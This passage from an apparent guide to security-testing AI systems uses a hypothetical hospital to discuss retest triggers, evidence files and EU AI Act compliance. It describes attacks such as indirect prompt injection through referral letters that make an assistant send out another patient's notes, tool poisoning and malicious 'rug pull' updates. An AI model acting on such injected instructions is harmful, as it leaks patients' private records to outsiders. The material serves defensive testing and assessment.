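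OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the repair, so its account describes the cycle without showing how well it works. Training against one attacker may also produce a defence fitted to that attacker's methods. The earlier comparison of PISmith and RL-Hammer showed signs of this problem, and testing against a held-out set of human attacks would help detect it.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. The Decoder calls this misleading. The comparison fails in at least one way, because a scammer has to fool people one at a time, while wording that works on one copy of a model may work on every copy. An attack developed against one product could therefore expose a hospital that uses a different product built on the same model.

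OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates someone with a believable story. The hospital's test letters should therefore include plausible requests from a clinic as well as commands to ignore previous instructions. OpenAI has continued to automate its search for attacks with a later model, GPT-Red.

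### When to test again

The hospital can't run 30 tester-days after every change, so it should decide in advance what each kind of change requires.

| Trigger | Why the old result may not hold | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital retrains the classifier | New parameters have different weak points | New searches for altered scans, then the extraction and privacy tests |
| The supplier changes the language model | The new model may follow hidden text more readily | Regression suite, held-out letters and harmless letters |
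| Someone changes a prompt, filter, tool or permission | The change may open a new route | The program that makes forbidden requests, then attacks on that route |
| An outside component receives an update | The update may be faulty or malicious | Checks of the file and its permissions, then the affected tests |
| An incident or near miss occurs | An attacker may have found something the testers missed | The same attack on the test system, then variants |
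| MITRE releases a new ATLAS | The coverage matrix may lack a technique | A comparison of the two releases, then tests for new rows |
| A year passes without a full test | Attack methods have improved | An adaptive test, preferably by new testers |

How long to wait before testing again is a matter of judgement. MITRE advises repeating red-team exercises when the threats, the system or its intended use changes, but sets no fixed period. For example, a hospital that starts using the assistant for children's records should review its threat model even if the software hasn't changed.

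The hospital should repeat the test even if the supplier claims its new model is more capable. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini's general abilities improved greatly from early 2024 without a similar gain in resistance to injection, and that better instruction-following sometimes made a model easier to attack. The hospital should ask for notice of model changes in its contract. It can also send the same small set of test letters every day, because a sudden change in the results may indicate an unannounced update.

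Updates to tools deserve the same suspicion as new tools. MITRE describes a "rug pull", in which an attacker publishes a useful component, waits until people rely on it, and then releases a malicious version. Buyers tend to check a component most carefully before they adopt it, but a check at that stage would miss this attack because the malicious version comes later.

Most new catalogue releases will need only a short review. Cunningham and Dotter report that the ATLAS website now has a filter for technique maturity. The filter can help put the new entries in order, but the maturity grades are inconsistent, so they are a poor reason to exclude any entry.

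### One new entry, from release to repair

MITRE added Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) on 30 September 2025. To illustrate such a review with invented events and results, suppose the hospital already had a coverage matrix based on the previous release.

The planner compares the two releases, finds the new identifier and reads its entry. The entry covers email and any other tool that may be used to write or send the data, which can end up in an inbox, in a document or on a server.

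The planner therefore lists everything the assistant can write, including saved summaries as well as messages sent with the messaging tool. Summaries are easier to overlook, but the hospital automatically sends each signed summary to the referring clinic, so their text can also leave the hospital. The matrix gets two rows because the entry covers both the misuse of legitimate tools and the use of malicious ones.

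| Part of AML.T0086 | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker misuses a legitimate tool | Tested | Any clinic can send a letter, and the assistant can send messages |
| The tool itself is malicious | Not applicable | Hospital staff wrote both tools |

The testers write 100 letters asking the assistant to include another patient's notes in its reply, and it tries to do so 22 times. The messaging tool blocks 15 of those messages because their addresses aren't on the approved list. The other seven reach the clinic that sent the letter, which is on the list. The testers then replace the language model with a program and find that the tool checks only the address and accepts any text if the address is approved.

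Removing the clinic from the list would stop the attack but also block ordinary replies. Requiring a doctor's approval would help, though a busy doctor might miss a paragraph about someone else. The hospital changes the tool so it can send only a signed summary of the open record, and only to the clinic that referred the patient. Doctors have to write any other message themselves.

In the retest, the program makes every request on the list and none of the forbidden ones gets through. The original letters fail too, and the assistant still answers all 200 harmless referrals. One variant letter partly works by getting the assistant to add an unrelated diagnosis from the same patient's record to the summary. The doctor might notice before signing. The hospital records this as a remaining risk and adds the seven successful letters, the variant and the program's requests to the regression suite.

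The entry has changed since its release and now refers to AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), which MITRE created in March 2026. Someone who read only the original version would have missed that connection. In July 2026 MITRE divided tool poisoning into three sub-techniques. One covers tools with hidden functions, such as an email tool that sends the right message but secretly copies it to the attacker. If the hospital buys a messaging tool, the "not applicable" label will no longer be correct.

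### Finding attacks between tests

A disclosure policy sets out how outsiders can report a weakness, which systems they may test, and what the organisation will do in return. The organisation usually promises not to take legal action against people who follow the policy. Without such a policy, a researcher who notices that the hospital's assistant follows instructions in letters may not know whom to tell, or may stay silent for fear of prosecution.

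Outside reports can reveal problems that a product's own testers missed. For example, Aim Security found EchoLeak in Microsoft's product, and Fortune (2025) notes that the browser company Brave disclosed a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The flaw was real, though Brave competes with Perplexity and so had a commercial reason to look for it.

A bug bounty pays for valid reports. It can attract people with skills the hospital could never hire full time, and it continues after a penetration test ends. The hospital shouldn't invite strangers to attack a live clinical service, so it would need to offer a copy with invented patients. It would also have to define a valid finding. A letter that worked once in 500 attempts may deserve payment if it released a patient's notes, but probably not if it changed the layout of a summary. The hospital can't estimate a success rate from bounty reports,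 because researchers rarely report failed attempts.

Live monitoring covers the product in real use, including letters and habits that testers didn't imitate. ETSI lists monitoring as a separate principle from testing. For agents, MITRE recommends logging the intermediate steps, the data opened, the tools used and the agent's identity. The hospital could then see that an assistant summarising one patient had searched for another, even if the summary looked normal.

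False alarms limit what monitoring can do. Suppose the hospital receives 500 letters a day and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them (invented figures), producing 150 false alarms in 30 days. If the detector also catches two real attacks in that time, only one alarm in 76 is real, and staff may stop reading the alarms. An alarm triggered by a refused tool call would probably be more useful, since ordinary work should rarely cause one. Altered scans leave no such sign, so the hospital would have to ask radiologists to reread a sample of the scans that the classifier had passed.

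There is little published evidence on how quickly the findings from all these sources get repaired. Shi and colleagues report success rates but no repair times, and OpenAI's account of Atlas gives neither success rates nor repair times. One example is EchoLeak, which Microsoft took about four months to repair even though the flaw was on its own servers.

The hospital can at least measure its own repairs, and it should count the unfinished ones. If developers repaired 12 of 20 findings in a median of 30 days and left eight open for more than 200 days (invented figures), a report that gave only the median would make the hospital look prompt. The report should also give the number of findings still open, their age and severity, and whether each "repaired" finding passed a retest with new variants of the attack or only with the original wording.

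## Writing the evidence file and judging one

An evidence file is the set of documents that links each threat to its test, result, repair and remaining risk. The hospital needs one because the people who ask about the product's security, such as a new manager, a customer or an inspector, usually weren't present for the testing. A folder of test reports is a poor substitute because it may show what the testers found but not what anyone did about it.

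### What the file contains

| Part | What the hospital records | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Product and versions | The classifier file's hash, the supplier's version number for the language model, the prompts, filters and tool permissions | Whether the tested product is the one in use |
| Threat model | What the hospital protects, from whom, and what the attacker can do | Whether the tests match the dangers |
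| Coverage matrix | A status and reason for every technique, and the ATLAS release | What the testers left out |
| Acceptance criteria | Each pass mark, who approved it and when | Whether the pass marks came before the results |
| Methods and logs | The attacks, the settings and every attempt, including failures | Whether the success rates are right |
| Findings | What happened, how often, the harm and the owner | Whether anyone is responsible for each weakness |
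| Repairs and retests | What changed, in which version, and how old and new attacks fared | Whether the repair worked |
| Accepted risks | The weakness, the reason, the controls relied on, a signature and an expiry date | Whether the acceptance is still valid |

ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail of how they operate and manage their models, datasets and prompts. ETSI only recommends a log of changes to system prompts and other settings, but the hospital should treat that log as compulsory. Adding a warning to the prompt made one attack on Gemini much less effective, so a developer who deleted a similar line could undo a fix without changing the model.

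Every entry should cite the identifiers of the entries it depends on, so that a reader can trace any threat to its test, or an accepted risk back to the result behind it. The acceptance criteria also need a reliable date, which the hospital can establish by storing them in a system that records every edit or by sending a copy to someone outside the project before the test begins.

### One finding, from technique to signature

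The table below shows a file entry for the messaging fault described earlier, in which a clinic's letter made the assistant send out another patient's notes. Everything in the table except the two ATLAS identifiers is invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Technique | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, reached through AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection |
| Threat | An outside clinic obtains the notes of a patient it did not refer |
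| Criterion | No forbidden message gets through when a program makes every request on an agreed list; approved 6 October 2025 |
| Test | 14 October, release 4.1: 100 letters, then the program |
| Result | Fail: 7 letters released notes, and the tool accepted any text for an approved address |
| Repair | Release 4.2 sends only a signed summary of the open record, and only to the referring clinic |
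| Retest | 11 November, release 4.2: the program and the 100 letters all failed; 1 of 40 variants added an unrelated diagnosis to a summary |
| Closed | Release of another patient's notes; signed by the head of security |
| Accepted until 12 May 2026 | Release of an unrelated diagnosis from the same patient's record; the control is the doctor who reads and signs each summary; signed by the medical director |

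The finding ends in two entries because the repair removed one harm but left a smaller one. If the hospital had marked the whole finding "closed", the record would no longer have shown the unrelated diagnosis. The closure rests mainly on the program's requests, because 100 failed letters alone would still be compatible with a success rate of about 3%.

The medical director signs the acceptance of the remaining risk because it concerns patients' privacy and a doctor's attention, which a developer can't judge alone. If the hospital later lets the assistant send summaries without a doctor's signature, the acceptance is no longer valid, even if it hasn't expired.

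### Who did the testing

Internal testers know the product and can test every change at little expense. Their account of what they tried and what happened is credible, especially if they keep full logs. Their judgement that the product is safe enough to use is weaker evidence, because their employer benefits from that conclusion. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warn that an internal team may never recommend a drastic step such as blocking a release. An external team may be more willing to recommend such a step but often has no power to enforce it. The file should therefore record the testers' recommendation separately from the hospital's decision, so that a reader can see when a manager overruled them.

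Hired testers can attest to the results for one version, within a stated scope and period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that penetration tests can find critical weaknesses that even highly qualified in-house teams missed, though they don't replace those teams. But the hospital is the client, so it pays the testers and usually sets the scope. The contract can protect the testers' independence by letting the hospital correct factual errors but not rewrite conclusions. The report should also list the days spent, the access given and anything the hospital ruled out of scope.

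Accreditation means that another body has checked an assessor's competence and procedures. In the EU system, private bodies assess products, and a national accreditation body assesses and monitors those private bodies. An accredited assessor can therefore attest that it examined a product against particular requirements using a reviewed procedure, but it may not have tried every relevant attack.

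Accreditation also does not remove the financial link. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised relying on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. All four authors work at Germany's accreditation body, so they know the system well but also have a stake in it.

The hospital could sensibly have its own staff run the regression suite and outsiders carry out the yearly adaptive test. It could add an accredited assessor where a law or a customer requires one.

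### Sharing results without spreading attacks

The full file contains working attacks, details of open weaknesses and perhaps the supplier's trade secrets, so the hospital can't give it to everyone who asks. It can prepare versions for different readers:

- A public summary gives the versions tested, the scope, the success rates, the number of open findings and the areas nobody tested.
- A customer who signs a confidentiality agreement also gets the findings and repairs, but not the wording of letters that worked.
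- An authority entitled to the full file gets everything, with trade secrets marked.

If even a confidential copy is too risky, the assessor can read the logs on site. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, suggest developing the idea of "transparency centers" for machine-learning systems. These are secure facilities where companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei let visitors inspect source code. The hospital can also print the full file's hash in the public summary, so that an authority can later confirm that nobody has altered the file.

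Confidentiality shouldn't hide a danger from the people exposed to it. ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats the developers cannot resolve, and requires operators to tell users. The hospital's doctors need to know that a letter may cause an unrelated diagnosis to appear in a summary, but they don't need to see the letter itself. ETSI also recommends that developers share their test findings with operators, so the hospital has a reason to ask its language-model supplier for more than a published system card.

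Public reports often leave out too much. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and found that only half published specific examples of harmful behaviour. They accept that examples can help attackers, but they want reports to name any significant risks the team knowingly left untested, so readers can tell whether the exercise covered their own use.

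### Questions for an assessor

An assessor rarely has time to repeat the whole test. These questions help find the parts of a file that need a closer look.

| Question | Sign of trouble | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this technique not apply? | No reason, or one that nobody can check | Nobody considered it, or testing it was inconvenient |
| Did anyone design attacks against these defences? | Only stored attacks | The product resists familiar wording and little else |
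| Is the tested version the one in use? | Different hashes, version numbers or prompts | The results describe another product |
| Which tests failed? | None | The attacks were weak, the scope was narrow, or someone removed results |
| Who attacked the product again after the repair? | "Closed" without a retest | The only evidence is the developer's word |
| When did the hospital set the criteria? | After the test, or no date | Someone chose a pass mark to fit the result |
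| How much time and access did testers have? | A few hours for a whole product | They tried only what was easy |
| Who accepted the remaining risk? | No name, or an expired date | Nobody is managing it |

Reasons for marking an attack "not applicable" deserve particular attention because people confuse the attacks. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), practitioners explained why they considered particular attacks relevant or irrelevant. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data, which is sensible if true. But five replies dismissed evasion by referring to the training data, which evasion doesn't change, and nobody could have spotted this mistake from a status alone.

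Even a sensible reason may be incomplete. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 17% of respondents who kept outsiders away from their training data had taken more than half of it from public sources. An attacker could have tampered with that data before the organisation collected it. If the hospital writes in its file that nobody outside can reach the scan archive, the assessor should also ask where the scans came from.

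An evidence file in which the product passed every test is more worrying than one that records several failures. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined found problematic behaviour. The assessor can ask whether the attacks that failed against the product worked on a version without the defence.

Other signs can have innocent explanations. For example, the supplier may have updated the language model a week after the test. The file is still usable if it records the change and the regression results for the new version. If an entry is missing, the reviewer should ask about it before giving a failing grade.

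The assessor should choose which findings to trace, because the hospital would offer its tidiest ones. For a file with 20 findings, the assessor might pick three and follow each from technique to signature. The assessor could also check the reported success rates against the logs and watch a tester repeat one attack.

### What surveys show about practice

The usual starting point is a 2020 study by Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft, who interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. A large majority of the organisations felt unprepared. The paper's introduction gives the figure mentioned earlier, 25 of 28 without the right tools, but the detailed results give 22 of 25 because three government organisations didn't answer the question satisfactorily.

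Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries had already been tested against such attacks, and one respondent expected the supplier of a rented service to provide robust models. An evidence file would expose this assumption because it would have no test linked to it. The study left out start-ups and mostly covered organisations in the United States and Europe, so it best describes established companies before ATLAS existed.

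In a 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about real attacks. About 17% said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five people (3.6%) described an attack on the machine learning itself. Two of those cases involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. In a clearer case, workers hired to label training data feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work. The hospital also depends on people to label its scans, so its threat model should probably include them.

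Organisations in that survey had more safeguards if they had already experienced a circumvention, expected to become a target or had used AI for longer. Company size made no clear difference. The link with past circumventions could mean that organisations add protection after an incident, or that those with more safeguards notice more incidents. In the 2023 survey, 32.8% of organisations let outsiders both query their model and see its outputs, while 25.1% gave outsiders no access. Knowledge of AI security had no clear effect on how much access organisations gave.

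Kakkad and colleagues published the newest and smallest of the academic surveys in February 2026, but they recruited some of its 12 professionals at a 2023 conference. Eight of the 12 had experience with neural networks. Seven of those eight knew convolutional networks, a type widely used for images, but only four of the eight saw potential security problems in them.

Larger business surveys suggest that checking has become more common. The World Economic Forum reports that the share of organisations assessing the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The 2026 survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. The respondents included executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, who may not know what their technical staff do. "Assessing" could mean anything from an adaptive penetration test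 to reading a supplier's answers to a questionnaire.

There is some evidence that managers and technical staff view their organisations' AI risk management differently. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, of 536 practitioners and 57 senior executives. Half of the executives said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of the practitioners. The survey covered AI used in security work, and the two groups may have come from different organisations. Even so, the gap gives an assessor good reason to interview the testers and developers as well as the manager who presents the file.

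Researchers rarely get to watch the testing itself, so most of what is known about practice comes from people describing their own work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* relied on 22 interviews partly because access to the workplaces was restricted. The researchers read participants' published datasets and papers beforehand to make idealised accounts less likely. *Organization Matters* (2025) also used interviews, with 17 people in China, including internal, outsourced and independent testers.

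### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre is protection that reassures people without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming comes close to security theatre when companies and officials present it as an answer to every concern about generative AI. They base this argument on the six exercises, a review of 104 research papers and public comments sent to NIST.

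The red-teaming exercises reviewed showed no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what a report should contain. Some teams had goals as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. None of the exercises led to a decision to withhold the model. The developers proposed or made repairs instead, but often published too little for outsiders to judge whether the repairs had worked.

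Feffer and colleagues' charge of "theatre" applies only to treating such an exercise as proof of safety. They also found that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their evidence comes from six published cases from 2023 or earlier, and they acknowledge that companies may do more in private. The fact that no release was blocked is weak evidence by itself, since a developer may have fixed the problem well enough.

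*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) extends the criticism, noting that many exercises test a model but neglect the larger product around it, where the hospital's messaging fault lay. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) adds that repeating an exercise may not widen its coverage if the organisation assembles the team the same way each time. A file that shows five yearly tests by the same two specialists may therefore contain less evidence than it seems to.

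Feffer and colleagues propose questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, covering the version tested, the threat model, the team's resources, the measure of success and who must make the repairs. The hospital's file would contain answers to most of them. But a team can answer these questions as mechanically as it can tick off a catalogue, and Feffer and colleagues leave evaluating their list to future research. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends making active attacks central to security audits instead of relying on checklists.

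Another remedy is to let people outside the project report flaws at any time. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send a report to every developer whose system may have the same flaw. The last proposal suits language models because an attack on one often works on others. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends supplementing formal tests with bug bounties that pay according to a flaw's impact and set clear expectations for rapid repair.

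Outside reporting makes security theatre harder to sustain, because the organisation doesn't choose who looks or what they look for. It works best for products the public can use. Few outsiders will use the hospital's assistant, so most relevant reports will probably concern its underlying language model and arrive through the supplier. The hospital should record each report in the file with the date it arrived and either the test it prompted and the result, or the reason for not testing.

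## What European regulators ask to see

Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can ask for much of what the hospital keeps in its evidence file. Most duties fall on the provider, the body that places an AI system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The provider has to show how it made the product secure. The deployer, the body that uses the system professionally, has fewer duties. It mainly has to follow the provider's instructions, watch how the system behaves, keep its logs and report problems. A hospital in the EU is the provider of a classifier it built itself and a deployer of any system it buys.

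### The attacks named in Article 15(5)

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, the most strictly regulated systems the Act allows. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also lists attacks that the provider must address where appropriate.

| Attack in Article 15(5) | Matching evidence in the hospital's file |
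|---|---|
| Manipulating the training data (data poisoning) | The test with planted scans |
| Manipulating pre-trained components (model poisoning) | The check of the downloaded model |
| Inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples or model evasion) | The tests with altered scans |
| Confidentiality attacks | The extraction and membership-inference tests |
| Model flaws | No single test, because the Act doesn't explain the term |

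Prompt injection is missing from the list, but a provider would be unwise to leave it out, since a referral letter with hidden instructions is arguably an input designed to make the model make a mistake. The phrase "third parties" is also awkward for the hospital, because the clerk and the contractor in its threat model are insiders. A lawyer might argue that a clerk with a valid login is neither unauthorised nor a third party. The hospital should still test for the clerk's attack, because it has other legal duties to protect patients' records.

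The Act calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control" each attack. A penetration test mostly produces evidence about prevention. The hospital could use the record of whether anyone noticed the testers' refused searches to show that it can also detect an attack. An incident plan that staff have practised would provide evidence about the response.

The Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so the provider has to justify its own pass marks. Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested and the known circumstances that could affect it. A clinic that buys the classifier should therefore be able to read something about the tests without seeing the whole file.

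### Which date applies to a medical device

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its preamble blames late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. There are now two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
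- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

Medical devices are in the second group (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). But a device is high-risk under this route only if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that informs a diagnosis usually needs such an assessment, so a commercial chest-scan classifier would normally be high-risk from August 2028.

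Under certain conditions, EU device law exempts hospitals from most of its requirements, including outside assessment, for devices that they make and use only themselves. The hospital's own classifier might therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class if it meets those conditions, but the hospital should get legal advice before relying on this. It would lose the exemption if it also licensed the classifier to other hospitals, and the rest of this example assumes that it licenses the classifier.

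The language model's status depends on what the hospital intends it to do. A tool that only shortens letters may not be a medical device at all, while one that points doctors towards a diagnosis probably is. The Omnibus also narrows "safety component" to exclude systems that solely assist users or make a service more efficient. A provider that describes a summary tool in those words may not convince an authority if doctors rely on the summary to decide who needs treatment.

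The Commission can now limit some AI Act requirements for products whose own safety law already gives equivalent protection. It also has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how the Act fits with such laws, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. These changes may mean the hospital has to rearrange its documents, but it would still need the test results.

Legal 500 warns companies not to plan on a further extension, because the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear. A system on the market before the relevant date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless. So a private clinic buying a classifier in 2029 can't assume that a model first sold in 2027 met Article 15.

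| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models begins |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin |
| 14 October 2026 | The EU cites the first harmonised standard under the AI Act |
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines on the AI Act and product-safety laws are due |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to Annex III uses |
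| December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements apply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to medical devices and other Annex I products |

National law may add to this timetable. Italy has introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk systems. The penalties took effect on 30 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

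### How the evidence reaches an authority

The provider must prepare technical documentation before the product goes on sale and keep it up to date. Under Annex IV of the Act, the documentation must include the testing procedures and metrics used, the cybersecurity measures, and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. It must also include test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible, so submitting only the successful retests would not be enough.

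The provider of a medical device keeps one set of documents for both the AI Act and device law, and must keep it for ten years after the product goes on the market. The hospital's evidence file already contains most of the security material, but it would still need an index showing which entry covers which requirement, because an assessor who starts from Article 15 won't know that the relevant result is under AML.T0015.

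The next step is the conformity assessment, a check of the product against the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, such as recruitment, the provider does this check itself. It reviews its own documents, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product, and no authority has to read the security tests before the sale. For the hospital's classifier, the assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work.

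Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after it has tried other reasonable ways to check the product. The hospital should therefore keep a working copy of the test system as well as the reports.

Too few bodies may be able to do this. The Omnibus lets bodies already designated under product-safety laws assess high-risk AI systems, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the rules start to apply to medical devices. The bodies can apply for full designation under the AI Act at any time. The hospital should ask its notified body whether it has applied, since a body competent to assess scanners may have little experience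 of attacking a classifier.

The assessment covers the product as it was when assessed. A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or the product's intended purpose, requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn in use, the provider can describe planned changes in advance, and those changes don't count as substantial. The hospital could include its regular retraining in such a plan, along with the tests that each new classifier must pass. A plan that allowed retraining but didn't include a search for altered scans that fool the new classifier but didn't fool the old one would be weak evidence of lasting security.

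After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse information about how the system performs throughout its life. It must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner for deaths and some other cases. Providers of medical devices report most incidents under device law instead. National authorities can ask for the documentation at any time, and a provider that gives them misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. The hospital should therefore correct an old success rate if it finds that the grader was unreliable.

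### What a harmonised standard would add

A provider can follow a harmonised standard or try to show in its own way that it meets the Act. Following the standard brings a presumption of conformity, which means a regulator treats the product as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise (Help Net Security, *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment*, 2026). The presumption begins only when the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, and it covers only the requirements that the standard addresses.

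In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to develop the AI Act standards. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026, one standard was ready and the rest were still in development.

The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, including the provider's procedures for monitoring a product after sale. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the AI Act's article on quality management. The standard creates no presumption that a classifier resists altered scans, so a supplier could truthfully advertise that it follows a harmonised AI Act standard without having tested its product against any attacks.

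### The cybersecurity draft

The standard for Article 15(5) is still a draft, prEN 18282, which appeared in May 2026 as CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The full text is for sale, and a free sample contains the contents list, the introduction and some of the definitions. The contents list shows which subjects the draft covers but not what it requires for each, though the headings on testing closely match work the hospital has already planned.

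| Heading in the draft | Matching part of the hospital's file |
|---|---|
| Life cycle triggers | The list of changes that lead to a new test |
| Poisoning resistance testing | Results for planted scans |
| Identification of relevant adversarial attacks | The threat model and coverage matrix |
| Test design and execution | Methods, settings and logs |
| Attacker knowledge assumptions | What each attacker knows and what access the testers had |
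| Confidentiality testing | Results for model extraction and membership inference |
| Model or algorithm exploitation testing | Unclear from the heading alone |
| Composite and red-team testing | Attacks that combine several techniques |
| Acceptance criteria | Pass marks, with the date and reason for each |

The documentation must describe, under separate headings, the circumstances in which the system operates, its vulnerabilities, the threats and the risks. Another heading covers the technical measures and testing, and another covers the instructions for use. An earlier clause links vulnerabilities to threats and measures, much as an evidence file does.

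The page numbers give a rough idea of how detailed the draft is. The clause on testing runs from page 36 to page 39. Acceptance criteria begin on page 39, as does the next clause, on documentation, so the criteria can't take up more than a few paragraphs. The draft is therefore unlikely to contain a numerical limit for every kind of attack. The clause on threats to generative models, including language models, begins on page 35 and ends by page 36, compared with about two pages for data poisoning. It may be too short to help much with planning injection tests.

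CEN and CENELEC define direct and indirect prompt injection separately, which fills a gap in the Act's list. Their definition of a confidentiality attack includes model extraction, membership inference and the theft of system prompts. They define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation". A cropped scan might not fit that definition, although it would fit their broader definition of model evasion. A provider that tested only small changes to pixels could therefore use the standard's terms correctly and still miss the simple edits that real attackers tend to prefer.

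The introduction also allows a provider to use an alternative when a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided it justifies the alternative in the technical documentation. This is sensible for the rented language model, because the hospital can't test how its supplier trained it. But it could also become an easy excuse, so an assessor should ask why the technique was unattainable and whether the alternative addresses the same attack.

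The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so the hospital would still need an ordinary penetration test.

### The 2026 enquiry and its uncertain result

In an enquiry, national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft. The German comment period on prEN 18282 ended on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. The result of the European enquiry does not appear to be public. The Parliament's October timeline still described every AI Act standard except EN 18286 as in development.

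A catalogue entry from June gave 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. That date may slip, since the same entry shows that CEN and CENELEC sent the draft out for enquiry in May 2026 instead of August 2025, when it was due. Even after publication, following the standard gives no presumption of conformity until the EU cites it in the Official Journal. The draft's cover page also carries a warning not to call it a European Standard.

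Comments from the enquiry may not change the first edition of prEN 18282 much. To speed up the delayed AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft that passed its enquiry could go straight to publication without the usual formal vote, and that they would deal with comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, someone who commented that the section on language models was too short might have to wait for a second edition. The two bodies describe the shortcut as exceptional and temporary.

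The hospital can use the draft as a checklist now, as long as it records the draft's date in its file and doesn't claim conformity. When the final version appears, someone should compare it with the draft, as the planner does with releases of ATLAS.

### ETSI's finished standard

ETSI adopted EN 304 223, its baseline standard for AI security, on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It is a European standard but not a harmonised one, because the EU has not cited it under the AI Act. Following it therefore gives a provider useful evidence of good practice, but not a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

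In ETSI's documents, a provision with "shall" is a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard, while one with "should" is a recommendation.

| Subject | ETSI EN 304 223 | Draft prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing before release | Shall | A clause on testing requirements |
| Independent testers | Should | No heading |
| Treating a major update as a new version and testing it again | Should | A heading on life-cycle triggers |
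| Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge | Not covered | A heading |
| Acceptance criteria | Not covered | A heading |
| A published policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Shall | No heading |

A supplier could therefore meet every ETSI requirement using only its own testers and without retesting after a major update. It could also choose a very light test, since ETSI asks only that developers test their products "as part of a security assessment process". A vulnerability scan might satisfy that wording. If the hospital writes EN 304 223 into a contract, it should make the recommendations it cares about mandatory and specify the kind of test.

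Some requirements apply to the hospital as well. ETSI treats an organisation that creates or adapts a model and also runs it as both a developer and a system operator. Such an organisation has to rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use, so it can't rely on the supplier's system card alone. It also has to tell users before it updates a model. ETSI recommends that developers offer preview access to new versions, which would let the hospital run its regression suite before its doctors depend on the change.

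ETSI has planned a companion document, TS 104 216, to explain how to assess whether a system meets these provisions. EN 304 223 already refers readers to it, but techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it in January 2026 as still in development. Without a shared assessment method, one assessor might accept a page of scan results as "testing" while another demanded adaptive attacks. A certificate of compliance with EN 304 223 is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the assessor did.

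### The supplier's model and Article 55

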